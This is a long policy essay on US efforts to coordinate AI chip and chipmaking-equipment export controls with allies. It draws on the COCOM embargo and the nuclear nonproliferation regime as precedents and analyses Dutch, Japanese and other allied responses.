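Defenders of a competitive policy can reply that the United States and China are rivals whatever anyone calls their relationship. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that their AI race will intensify as part of a wider strategic competition. The two governments disagree about Taiwan and trade, and each has reason to worry about the other's armed forces. Changing the vocabulary would settle none of this and could do harm if it made officials less alert to espionage. Talk of an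 arms race also did not stop Washington and Moscow from signing arms control treaties.

This reply is right about the rivalry, but a rivalry does not have to be a race. Countries can compete for decades in trade, science and military power without believing that whoever reaches a certain point first wins everything. Calling the rivalry a race adds that belief. In *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity measures how much worse it is for a team if its rival succeeds. Suppose American and Chinese leaders both came to believe that the other side's success would be as bad as a disaster. Enmity could then double from 0.5 to 1, even if neither country had built anything new. With a gap of 0.2, the level of safety the leader could maintain would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

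There is no good evidence that a lead of a few months in AI would have permanent effects, so the arms race framing probably overstates what either country would lose by coming second, which gives both a reason to take more risk than they should. If a Chinese lead would make repression permanent across the world, that might justify very large risks, and it would be foolish to hide it for the sake of calm.

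Washington could reduce the danger without giving up the chip controls by saying which military or other dangerous uses they are meant to prevent, and what China could do to have them relaxed. Raimondo's promise never to let China catch up left Beijing nothing to gain from restraint. Beijing would probably doubt a softer explanation while it still couldn't buy the chips, so Washington would also have to relax some controls when China met the conditions.

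## What do Cold War export controls and the nuclear regime show?

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran an embargo against the Soviet Union through a committee called COCOM. The United States also worked with the Soviet Union to build the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons. In both cases, Washington had to stop friendly governments from doing things they wanted to do.

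### How COCOM worked

The United States and its West European allies set up COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949. Japan joined in 1952, and nearly every NATO country eventually belonged. Members kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear goods, and industrial goods with military uses, such as advanced machine tools and computers. The committee operated without a treaty, and each government wrote the lists into its own law, licensed its own companies and punished its own offenders.

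Every member had to agree before the committee added an item to a list, so West Germany could block a US proposal to list drilling equipment. Selling the most sensitive listed goods to a communist country as an exception also required every member's agreement, so the United States could veto a British sale of a listed computer to Poland. Unanimity kept the lists fairly short but made them hard to get around. For less sensitive goods, governments could grant exceptions themselves and inform the committee.

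Washington got its allies to join the embargo on the Soviet bloc while they still relied on American aid to rebuild after the Second World War. Under the Battle Act of 1951, a country that shipped embargoed goods to the bloc could lose that aid, although presidents granted waivers and never cut anyone off. As Europe recovered, its governments pushed back and secured large cuts to the embargo lists in 1954. Since the Korean War, Washington had also insisted on stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain stopped applying the stricter rules in 1957, and most of the other allies followed.

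The political scientist Michael Mastanduno argues in *Economic Containment* (1992), a history of COCOM, that the committee depended on restrained American leadership. The allies would support an embargo on goods of clear military value, but not an attempt to weaken the whole Soviet economy. They also watched how Washington treated its own exporters. In the 1970s the United States came to use more exceptions to the embargo than any other member, which made it harder to ask others to give up sales. Dutch and Japanese companies could object on the same grounds to the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

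### The pipeline and the submarines

In the early 1980s West European companies were helping the Soviet Union build a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. Several European manufacturers built the pipeline's turbines to General Electric designs, so the order covered contracts they had already signed.

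The allies had never agreed to put this equipment on COCOM's lists. They also noticed that Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver, and West Germany and Italy backed theirs. Washington then cut the offending companies off from American oil and gas technology. In November 1982 Reagan lifted the sanctions in return for allied promises to study East-West trade and strengthen COCOM. France denied having promised anything, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

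The second dispute began with a secret sale. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold a Soviet shipyard large computer-controlled milling machines, and the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg supplied the controls. COCOM's lists covered the machines, so the companies described them as simpler models on their licence applications. When the sale became public in 1987, American officials said that it had helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. (Soviet submarines had already begun to get quieter, so the machines' contribution is disputed.)

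In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years, and barred both parent companies from federal contracts, with some exceptions. Neither Japan nor Norway defended the sale. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine, lengthened prison sentences for export offences and hired more inspectors, and Norway tightened its controls.

In both disputes Washington punished companies in allied countries, but their governments helped only in the Toshiba case. Toshiba had broken a rule that Japan itself had accepted, so the Japanese government could enforce it without giving way to a foreign power. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, Washington was trying to impose a rule that its allies had rejected. Toshiba also had a large American market to lose. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the agreed rule from that of the market, but the pipeline dispute suggests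 that controlling access to American technology was not enough to make allied governments give in.

### Why the superpowers worked together

The first American plan for sharing control of nuclear technology, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. It would have put dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under the control of an international body. In work reviewed by *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), both superpowers instead shared nuclear technology with their allies in the 1950s, and then created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to put safeguards on such help.

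The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) followed in 1968. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) explains it as collusion between the superpowers. In its account, most countries preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied voluntarily. A few wanted the bomb anyway, and the superpowers had to coerce them, which was feasible only because there were so few.

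The superpowers also had to restrain each other. Suppose that arming an ally gives a superpower an advantage worth 3 and costs its rival 3. The ally then becomes harder to control, which costs its patron 2. These numbers are illustrative, and the table gives each superpower's total:

| | Moscow holds back | Moscow arms an ally |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington holds back** | Both 0 | Washington −3, Moscow +1 |
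| **Washington arms an ally** | Washington +1, Moscow −3 | Both −2 |

Each superpower did better by arming an ally, whatever the other did, but both preferred a world where neither armed its allies to one where both did. Restraint therefore required an agreement and a way to check that the other side was keeping it. In the mid-1960s, a committee advising President Johnson concluded that the United States could stop the spread of nuclear weapons only with Soviet help.

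Scholars disagree about what brought Washington and Moscow together. Coe and Vaynman emphasise trouble with newly nuclear-armed allies, such as France. The political scientist Nicholas Miller replies that China's first nuclear test, in 1964, mattered more. After the test, Washington dropped its plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, which had been the main obstacle to a deal with Moscow. In Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives most weight to Moscow's fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and its growing ability to strike the United States.

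Whereas a country with its own bomb needs its patron less, running data centres on American chips makes a country more dependent on Washington, at least until it finds another supplier. Each power therefore gains influence by selling chips to third countries and has little reason to join the other in refusing them. Coe and Vaynman's logic fits a dangerous open-weight model better than it fits chips, because anyone who downloads the model no longer needs its developer. If Nuti is right, cooperation on AI may have to wait until both governments feel vulnerable. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) also warns that great-power competition is now eroding the nuclear regime.

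### How Washington restrained its allies

Washington also had to keep its own allies from building nuclear weapons. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin argues that this was a separate aim of American grand strategy, alongside containing communism and promoting open markets. He groups the methods into legal measures such as treaties, coercive measures such as sanctions, and assurances such as promises to defend an ally. One reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald objects that the list is so broad that it is hard to say which American policies were not about nonproliferation. Another asks whether allies such as West Germany and South Korea were reassured by American promises or by the American troops stationed there.

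South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s and tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned in 1975 that the purchase would endanger the financing of South Korea's next power reactor and its security relationship with the United States. Seoul cancelled the deal early in 1976. Taiwan promised in 1976 to stop similar work but continued in secret. Washington did not force it to close its main research reactor until 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist had passed information to the CIA.

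These successes were unusual. Miller counted 22 cases in which the United States sanctioned a nuclear programme already under way, and only three succeeded. But in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that this count misses the policy's main effect, because the governments with the most to lose from sanctions never started a programme.

Suppose 20 governments want the bomb and 14 depend heavily on the United States. A believable threat of sanctions deters all 14. The other six go ahead, Washington imposes sanctions on them, and one gives up. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed gives a success rate of one in six, although the policy stopped 15 of the 20 programmes.

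Miller tested this with a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a data set of American sanctions and studies of individual countries. He measured dependence by trade, aid and the presence of American troops. The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, after Congress passed laws requiring penalties. From then on, countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq, which depended little on Washington, did so afterwards, according to a 2014 Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*.

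The threat of sanctions can also stop a programme that has already begun. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) finds that this works only if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated how likely sanctions were. South Korea and Taiwan fit, because both started before Congress had acted. His *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) describes how Iran, then an American client, scaled back its nuclear plans under American pressure in the 1970s. Iran sought the bomb again after the 1979 revolution ended its dependence on the United States and left Washington with little to withhold.

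In a roundtable on the book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) raise several objections. One is that other things changed in the 1970s: the NPT came into force in 1970, and the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group soon after India's 1974 test. Miller replies that the treaty alone was not enough, since South Korea, Pakistan, Libya and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. He adds that supplier controls should have held back countries everywhere, yet the countries that stopped starting programmes were those aligned with Washington. His answer is good, but with only about a dozen programmes to explain, a few unusual countries could change the result. Miller also had little direct evidence of what leaders in the threatened countries were thinking.

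Washington also made exceptions, setting aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme when it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The historian Jayita Sarkar argues in the roundtable that such waivers make American policy look selective. Washington faces the same temptation with AI controls, as the Trump administration showed when it hesitated over Megaspeed while a trade truce was at stake.

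Threats also need a credible promise that countries that comply won't be punished. Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that Washington has made this promise less credible. It backed the overthrow of Libya's ruler eight years after he gave up his weapons programmes, and it reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 despite evidence that Iran was keeping to its nuclear deal. Governments asked to restrict their chip companies may likewise wonder whether Washington will change the rules after they agree.

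### Suppliers are harder to restrain

Most of Miller's evidence concerns countries that wanted a weapon. The Netherlands and Japan, which Washington has asked to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, are suppliers, so they more closely resemble France and West Germany in the 1970s, when both exported nuclear technology over American objections.

Sarkar argues that Washington struggled to control this trade because supplier governments and their companies wanted the sales. The United States also needed West European and Japanese help to manage the decade's economic turmoil, which made it harder to punish them. Miller concedes that before 1980 European allies exported technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt. But he finds no clear case of a European government supporting such an export after 1980. If he is right,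 pressure on suppliers can work, though it took years.

Miller himself doubts that supplier controls achieve much without sanctions to enforce them. That would be a weakness in AI policy, which relies mainly on supplier controls. But fewer companies make advanced chips than make nuclear equipment, so a country that loses its supplier has fewer alternatives.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

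COCOM and the nuclear regime worked best where members had a clear list of items, few outsiders could supply them, cooperation brought a reward, and allies believed in the penalties. AI chips meet these conditions better than AI models do:

| Condition | COCOM | Nuclear regime | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear list | Yes, with frequent disputes over computers | Yes, based on materials and equipment | Yes, but thresholds change often | No agreed test of danger |
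| Few suppliers | Mostly members, plus some neutral countries | A small group that included the Soviet Union | One to three companies at many stages | Many developers, and anyone with a copy |
| Reward for cooperating | American protection and early aid | Civil nuclear technology and protection | Access to chips | Access to the best closed models |
| Believable penalties | For breaking agreed rules | For countries that depended on Washington | For companies that need American technology | Weak once copies spread |

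Offering the reward can also make the penalty more effective. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a civil nuclear programme gives a country skills useful for building weapons, but also makes secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. Selling chips to a friendly country could give Washington similar leverage. But if Washington stopped selling, that leverage would fade faster than it does with nuclear supply, because installed chips keep running for years, while reactors need fresh fuel.

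Commercial ownership makes AI harder to control than nuclear material. Governments ran the first nuclear programmes and bought most of their output. Private companies develop frontier models and make the chips, and they sell both to millions of customers. Export controls on chips therefore lose sales for companies that can lobby their governments. COCOM had this problem with computers and machine tools, so it is a better guide to controlling AI than the nuclear regime.

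AI also changes much faster than nuclear materials do. Plutonium has the same properties now as in 1945, but COCOM had to keep raising the performance threshold above which computers needed a licence, because ordinary machines kept passing it. A committee that needed every member's consent would struggle to revise chip thresholds each year. If each government set its own thresholds, companies could sell from whichever country had the loosest rules.

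Software is harder to control because anyone can copy it. Soviet spies stole designs from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviets still had to produce plutonium before they could test a bomb in 1949. The nuclear regime could survive such leaks because materials remained scarce, whereas someone who steals a model's weights already has the finished product.

There is also no agreed dangerous quantity of AI. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, so inspectors know how much missing material should alarm them. The nearest equivalent for AI is a threshold for the computation used in training, often set at 10^26 operations. Belfield explains that regulators intend this threshold to rise over time, so that it covers only the few largest models. But better methods reduce the computation needed for any given ability. If the requirement halved every year, a model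 that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below even the present threshold. A threshold that rises with the largest models can therefore miss smaller ones that are just as dangerous.

Finally, the allies trade far more with China than COCOM's members did with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union bought some machinery and sold oil and gas, but Western economies could manage without that trade. China is among the largest trading partners of Japan, South Korea and Germany. When Japan tightened its controls after the Toshiba case, Moscow had few ways to retaliate. Beijing can withhold rare earths or close its market, so an ally deciding whether to follow Washington must weigh Chinese penalties as well as American ones.

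## What can Washington use to bring other governments into line?

When Washington asks an ally to restrict sales to China, the ally stands to lose those sales and to suffer whatever Beijing does in return. Against these costs it can set the security it gains from a weaker Chinese military or AI industry, and anything Washington offers or threatens. It has reason to follow if:

security gain + American offers and threats > lost sales + Chinese retaliation

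Washington can try to change how an ally sees the danger, add rewards for following its controls or penalties for refusing, or reduce what the ally would lose by following them. The threat of a penalty counts as a reason to follow because the ally avoids the penalty by doing so.

### Why the other suppliers matter

The lost sales can be large. ASML earned 27 percent of its revenue in China in 2025 and about 16 percent in the United States, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 paper by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) reports that about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment went to China in the first three quarters of 2024.

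Beijing has also shown that it will retaliate. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated against the company, and the resulting chip shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

The security gain depends on whether other countries backfill, that is, sell China what the ally's companies no longer can. If they do, the ally has given up its sales for very little. Suppose following would cost an ally 7 in lost sales and retaliation. The numbers are illustrative:

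| | Other suppliers join | Other suppliers backfill |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales and retaliation | 7 | 7 |
| Security gain | 4 | 1 |
| What Washington must supply | 3 | 6 |

With two such allies, Washington must supply 3 to each, or 6 in all, if it negotiates with both at once and each trusts the other to join. If it presses one ally alone, that ally expects the other to backfill and holds out for 6. The other ally then needs only 3, because its competitor has already joined, for a total of 9. Coordination can also reduce retaliation by Beijing, which can punish one small country more easily than several large ones.

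The calculation is less favourable if a holdout can take over its competitor's customers. If those orders are worth 2, joining costs the holdout 9 instead of 7, and Washington must supply 5. This is still less than 6, but each ally is tempted to cheat once the others have joined. An agreement therefore needs a common starting date and a way to check that everyone is complying.

The United States is also a supplier, so allies have reason to watch what it lets its own companies sell, as they did under COCOM. Park points out that disputes within the Trump administration over selling H20 chips to China created doubt about American policy.

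### Persuasion and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The easiest tool to use is intelligence, which can convince an ally that the danger is greater than it thought. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified reports on what China could do with ASML's technology, and the Dutch government then restricted exports of the most advanced EUV machines. In October 2020 an internal Dutch defence ministry memo concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day face advanced weapons. The memo also mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, so it is hard to say how much the Dutch were influenced by the evidence rather than the alliance.

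Washington can negotiate controls through a standing forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM in 1996. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and each government then writes the lists into its own law. Every member must consent before an item is added. Russia is a member, and the European Commission has complained that Russia blocked important controls on emerging technologies. COCOM also required unanimity, but its main adversary, the Soviet Union, was not a member.

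Wassenaar would be a poor way to control AI chips even without Russia. Members can usually add items only once a year, and an addition can take up to three years. Under its founding document, the arrangement also "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which rules out a list aimed at China.

Governments have responded with an informal approach known as "Wassenaar minus one", in which like-minded countries adopt similar controls without waiting for Russia. The reported deal of early 2023 between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan worked this way, but it was slow. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls began only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the time to stock up. China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and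 Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

Such talks need officials who know the chip industry in detail. Benson and Linafelter report that BIS, the American licensing agency, has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments and lost experts who negotiated earlier deals. If they are right, Washington has weakened its ability to negotiate, the tool with the fewest drawbacks, and will have to rely more on tools with more drawbacks.

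### How a European machine can need an American licence

Washington can also claim authority over goods that foreign companies make abroad. The older method is the de minimis rule, which brings a foreign product under American licensing if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 percent for goods going to China. Only content that would itself need a licence for that destination counts toward that share, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

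Suppose a European company sells a Chinese chip factory a $50 million machine. The machine contains $15 million worth of American parts, but only $4 million worth would need a licence for export to China. Those controlled parts make up 8 percent of the machine's value, so the company needs no American licence under this test. If all the American parts counted, the share would be 30 percent and the company would need one.

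The foreign direct product rule depends on how a product was made, so it can cover goods with no American parts. In 2020 the first Trump administration used it to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, because TSMC's factories relied on American tools and software. Huawei had to close whole lines of business, and its revenue fell by 23 percent between 2019 and 2021.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the method to the chips inside chipmaking machines. The European company's machine would come under the new rule in four steps:

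1. The machine is one of the listed types of advanced chipmaking equipment.
2. It contains a chip, for example in its control unit, that came from a factory in Taiwan.
3. That factory used equipment based on American technology. BIS found such equipment to be so common that exporters must presume that any chip involved it.
4. The customer is in China.

The rule also removed the de minimis threshold for these machines if they contain an American-origin chip, so the 8 percent share no longer exempts them. Allen and Goldston conclude that the definition counts practically every chip as American-origin.

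The European company may still be able to ship the machine from Europe without an American licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted exporters located in 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. The exemption does not apply if the exporter or its parent company has its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The company's subsidiary in Singapore would need a licence to export the same machine, because Singapore is not on the list. South Korea and Taiwan are also not on it. A country outside the list can free its exporters from this requirement by adopting equivalent controls.

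For the Netherlands and Japan, the rule works mainly as a threat. Washington has claimed authority over their machines but chosen not to use it, and it could remove either country from the exempt list.

BIS also took backfilling into account in a parallel rule, which covers a wider range of equipment going to certain Chinese companies on the Entity List. If a foreign supplier can, without a licence, sell one of these companies a machine that does the same job, BIS normally considers applications to sell the controlled machine case by case. In that situation, refusing a licence would lose one supplier a sale without keeping the technology from China.

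### Lists, tariffs and conditions on chips

The Entity List also binds companies in allied countries. In December 2024 Washington added 140 companies to it. The list names specific companies, but a listed company can often set up a new one under another name, so in September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Nexperia dispute grew partly out of this rule, which Washington later suspended.

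Tariffs are much blunter, since a tariff on European cars puts pressure on the Dutch government through people who have nothing to do with chips. Benson and Linafelter warn that European governments may fear tariffs, or the loss of American weapons and intelligence, if they refuse to follow American controls. Such threats can be powerful because they can target anything an ally needs from the United States. But Washington also uses tariffs in disputes over trade and many other subjects, so an ally that follows the chip controls can't be sure of avoiding them.

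Washington can also attach conditions to chip exports. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also controlled model weights, gave close allies almost unrestricted access to American AI chips and limited how many most other countries could buy. Companies could get more by meeting American security requirements. The limits covered some members of the European Union, and two senior European commissioners protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk". The rule's main requirements never took effect, so nobody knows whether it would have changed governments' behaviour.

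Conditions on chip sales are useful with countries that want to buy many chips. They give Washington less power over the Netherlands, which it needs as a supplier, because limiting Dutch purchases could make the Dutch less helpful with ASML.

### What Washington can offer

An exemption from American licensing is the cheapest inducement, since it costs Washington no money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States extended its licensing requirements to many foreign-made goods bound for Russia, but exempted countries that adopted similar controls. The European Union's members and Japan were among the first. South Korea promised to impose substantially similar controls under its own law, and the Department of Commerce (2022) added it to the list of exempt countries on 10 March, a week after the first group. Taiwan joined in February 2023.

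An exempt company deals only with its own government, which saves paperwork and lets that government decide for itself. The exemption is attractive only because Washington imposed the burden it offers to lift. South Korea was also joining a coalition that already included nearly every other advanced economy, and it sold much less to Russia than to China. The case shows that exemptions can work quickly when other suppliers have joined and following loses them few sales, but not that exemptions would outweigh the loss of Chinese sales.

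Washington can cover more of the cost with investment. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, it gave TSMC and Samsung billions of dollars to build factories in the United States, on condition that they not greatly expand advanced production in China for ten years. These grants secured commitments from companies, but a government that wants to keep its chip industry at home may not see a factory in Arizona or Texas as a reward.

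In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program to help companies sell complete AI systems abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre services, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. If the Commerce Department selects a package, federal agencies can support it with loans, guarantees and other help, but it must still comply with export controls. The programme gives Washington something to offer governments that want AI and lack the money or skills to build it. It does much less for a country whose main concern is its exporters' Chinese revenue. (Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, also offers its members investment and access.)

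Park argues that Washington should acknowledge that its controls cost some allies more than others and should offset the difference. In the example above, that means covering each country's shortfall, which won't always be 3. If one ally loses 9 and another loses 5, offering both 3 leaves the first unwilling and gives the second more than it needs. Most of Washington's inducements are poorly suited to this, since an exemption is worth about as much to a company that sells little to China as to one that depends on sales there.

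### What allied law allows

An ally may agree with Washington and still lack the legal power to copy American rules. Allen and Goldston compared the laws of the main suppliers in March 2025:

| Government | Own controls on items outside Wassenaar | Controls on named companies | Rules for China alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, including advanced chipmaking equipment | Only through EU sanctions | No |
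| Germany | Yes, including some chipmaking equipment | Only through EU sanctions | No |
| Japan | Yes, including 23 types of chipmaking equipment | For weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | No |
| South Korea | Possible since August 2024, but not yet used for chips | Under UN sanctions | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes | For 12 categories of chipmaking equipment |

None of these governments had a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and none had publicly restricted sales to named Chinese AI or chip companies. Taiwan later did so, adding Huawei and SMIC to its own list in June 2025. The European Union cannot make up for these missing controls. It can require a licence to export an item, but each member state decides which licences to grant, and sanctions need every member's agreement.

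Benson and Linafelter appear to contradict part of this comparison when they write that the Dutch and Japanese governments "cannot apply unilateral controls" on items outside the Wassenaar lists. This is legally wrong. Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets a member control unlisted items for reasons of public security, and the Dutch government cited it when it restricted chipmaking machines in 2023. Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, in which Article 48 allows controls to maintain international peace and security. According to the December 2024 American rule, the exempted governments have the authority to control the equipment it covers, and Japan had already done so.

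There is less disagreement about whether these governments could reproduce the whole American system. Benson and Linafelter were discussing the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to bring allied controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. They acknowledge that both governments have already restricted their toolmakers, often discreetly, but argue that binding commitments would require difficult legislation. Their argument is plausible for a ban on China alone or a list of Chinese companies. It is less convincing for their own example, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older technology than EUV, because the Dutch government extended its controls on DUV machines under existing law in September 2024.

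The Netherlands and Japan can require a licence to export a particular machine to any country, and then refuse licences for China. They can't easily impose several other controls that American law does. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told the Senate in 2023 that the deal with the two countries would not stop their citizens from helping advanced Chinese chip factories. The deal also lacked controls on named companies and on goods that help China make its own chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore still sell China goods and services that American companies could not.

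Narrow laws also leave room for evasion. When Japan began requiring licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. Japan had no rule like the foreign direct product rule to control goods made abroad with its technology.

A government's willingness to act matters more than the wording of its law. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked a reluctant German government to stop Carl Zeiss, which makes optical components for ASML's machines, from sending such components to China. Yet four months later Germany used existing powers to control exports of other chipmaking equipment.

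### Will companies remove American technology?

The common objection to compulsion is that it drives foreign companies away from American suppliers. If a machine falls under American licensing because it contains an American chip or program, its maker has a reason to replace that part. Each company that does so takes business away from the United States and makes Washington's next threat less effective.

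This happened in the satellite industry after Washington tightened its controls in 1999. The European company Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. The company dropped the line in 2013, after it emerged that some of the American parts had needed licences. It had a strong commercial reason to avoid American technology but had failed to do so completely.

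Removing American technology from a chipmaking machine should be harder. A toolmaker would have to replace the American parts and also find chips from a factory that uses no American tools, because the December 2024 rule covers machines that contain foreign chips made with those tools. BIS presumes that no such factory exists. Toolmakers in the exempt countries also have less reason to try, since they can already export from home without an American licence. Benson and Linafelter criticize compulsion, but they name no allied company that has redesigned a machine to escape American law.

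The evidence of substitution is much stronger in China. Since December 2025, Beijing has required chip factories there to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. CSIS estimates that Chinese-made lithography machines meet only about 1 percent of the country's needs, so substitution in lithography is far from complete. The rule threatens Dutch and Japanese sales as well as American ones, and allies that expect to lose this business anyway could be more willing to follow Washington. But the rule gives ASML and its Japanese competitors a reason to sell as much as they can before Chinese machines improve.

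## Did the allies that make chips and chipmaking machines follow?

The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan have all adopted some of the export controls Washington wanted, though usually later and on fewer products than it asked. South Korea has not used its own law to restrict chip sales to China, but American rules bind its companies anyway. The Dutch and Japanese governments have been most reluctant to restrict older machines and the servicing of machines already in China. Congress is now close to passing a law that would press them to restrict both.

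### The machine that never shipped

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send one of its EUV machines to a customer in China. Washington could not block the sale under its own law because American parts made up too little of the machine's value. Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a pro-Trump newsletter piece by amuse on X. The licence lapsed in 2019 and ASML never shipped the machine. The Dutch have refused to allow EUV sales to China since.

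This refusal has probably held back Chinese chipmaking more than any later allied control. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to make AI chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which need several passes to print the finest patterns. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of error. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports an industry estimate that only about 40 percent of the chips SMIC makes this way work, compared with the usual 80 percent. At those rates, SMIC must process twice as many silicon wafers as a normal factory to get the same number of working chips.

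The Dutch could also block the sale at fairly low cost, because no competitor could fill the order instead and ASML had other customers for EUV machines in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

### The deal of January 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China without waiting for its allies. American toolmakers immediately lost business with advanced Chinese factories, while the Dutch company ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, could keep selling to them. At the end of January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to introduce their own controls. None of the three governments published the terms, which gave Beijing less to retaliate against.

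Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023 and cover 23 types of equipment, used in many steps of chipmaking from cleaning wafers and depositing thin films to etching and inspection. The Dutch rules followed on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Neither country's rules named China.

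Almost 11 months passed between the American controls and the Dutch ones, and Chinese companies knew from March 2023 that the restrictions were coming. That summer's surge in equipment imports also appears in ASML's accounts, where China's share of machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter to 46 percent in the third. ASML said that it was filling older Chinese orders it had previously been too busy to deliver, so stockpiling does not explain all of the increase. But the long notice let ASML deliver many of those orders before the rules applied.

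The Dutch controls also left out two slightly older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 Washington required American licences to ship those two models to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its controls to both models and took over the licensing from Washington. In April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment to the controls.

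Even so, Chinese companies kept buying the machines that remained available. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, Hindustan Times reports. By one estimate, China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, when the Dutch and Japanese rules were already in effect, and has reached at least 340. Many of these machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, which the 2023 deal was not meant to stop, but SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's AI processors.

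### Backfilling and servicing

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department complained that foreign suppliers were taking over sales that American companies had given up. An investigation led by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, later found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers' combined equipment sales to Chinese state-owned companies had risen from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, as amuse on X reports.

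These figures show how much trade the controls still allowed. They are weak evidence of backfilling because they include American companies such as Applied Materials, which earns a bigger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. To show backfilling, Washington would need cases in which an allied company sold a Chinese factory a machine that an American competitor could not get a licence to sell.

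The American and allied rules differ more clearly on servicing. Chipmakers depend on ASML's engineers to keep its machines running and to improve their performance (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The January 2023 deal left Dutch and Japanese engineers free to do this work at advanced Chinese factories, while American citizens need a licence to do it there.

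A ban on new sales does not affect the 340 machines that China already has. A ban on servicing would gradually make them less reliable and would disrupt production soonest, but it could also help China learn to do without ASML. Hindustan Times cites a lithography specialist, under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein, who expects that a Chinese company would hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study them. That could expose some of ASML's technical secrets.

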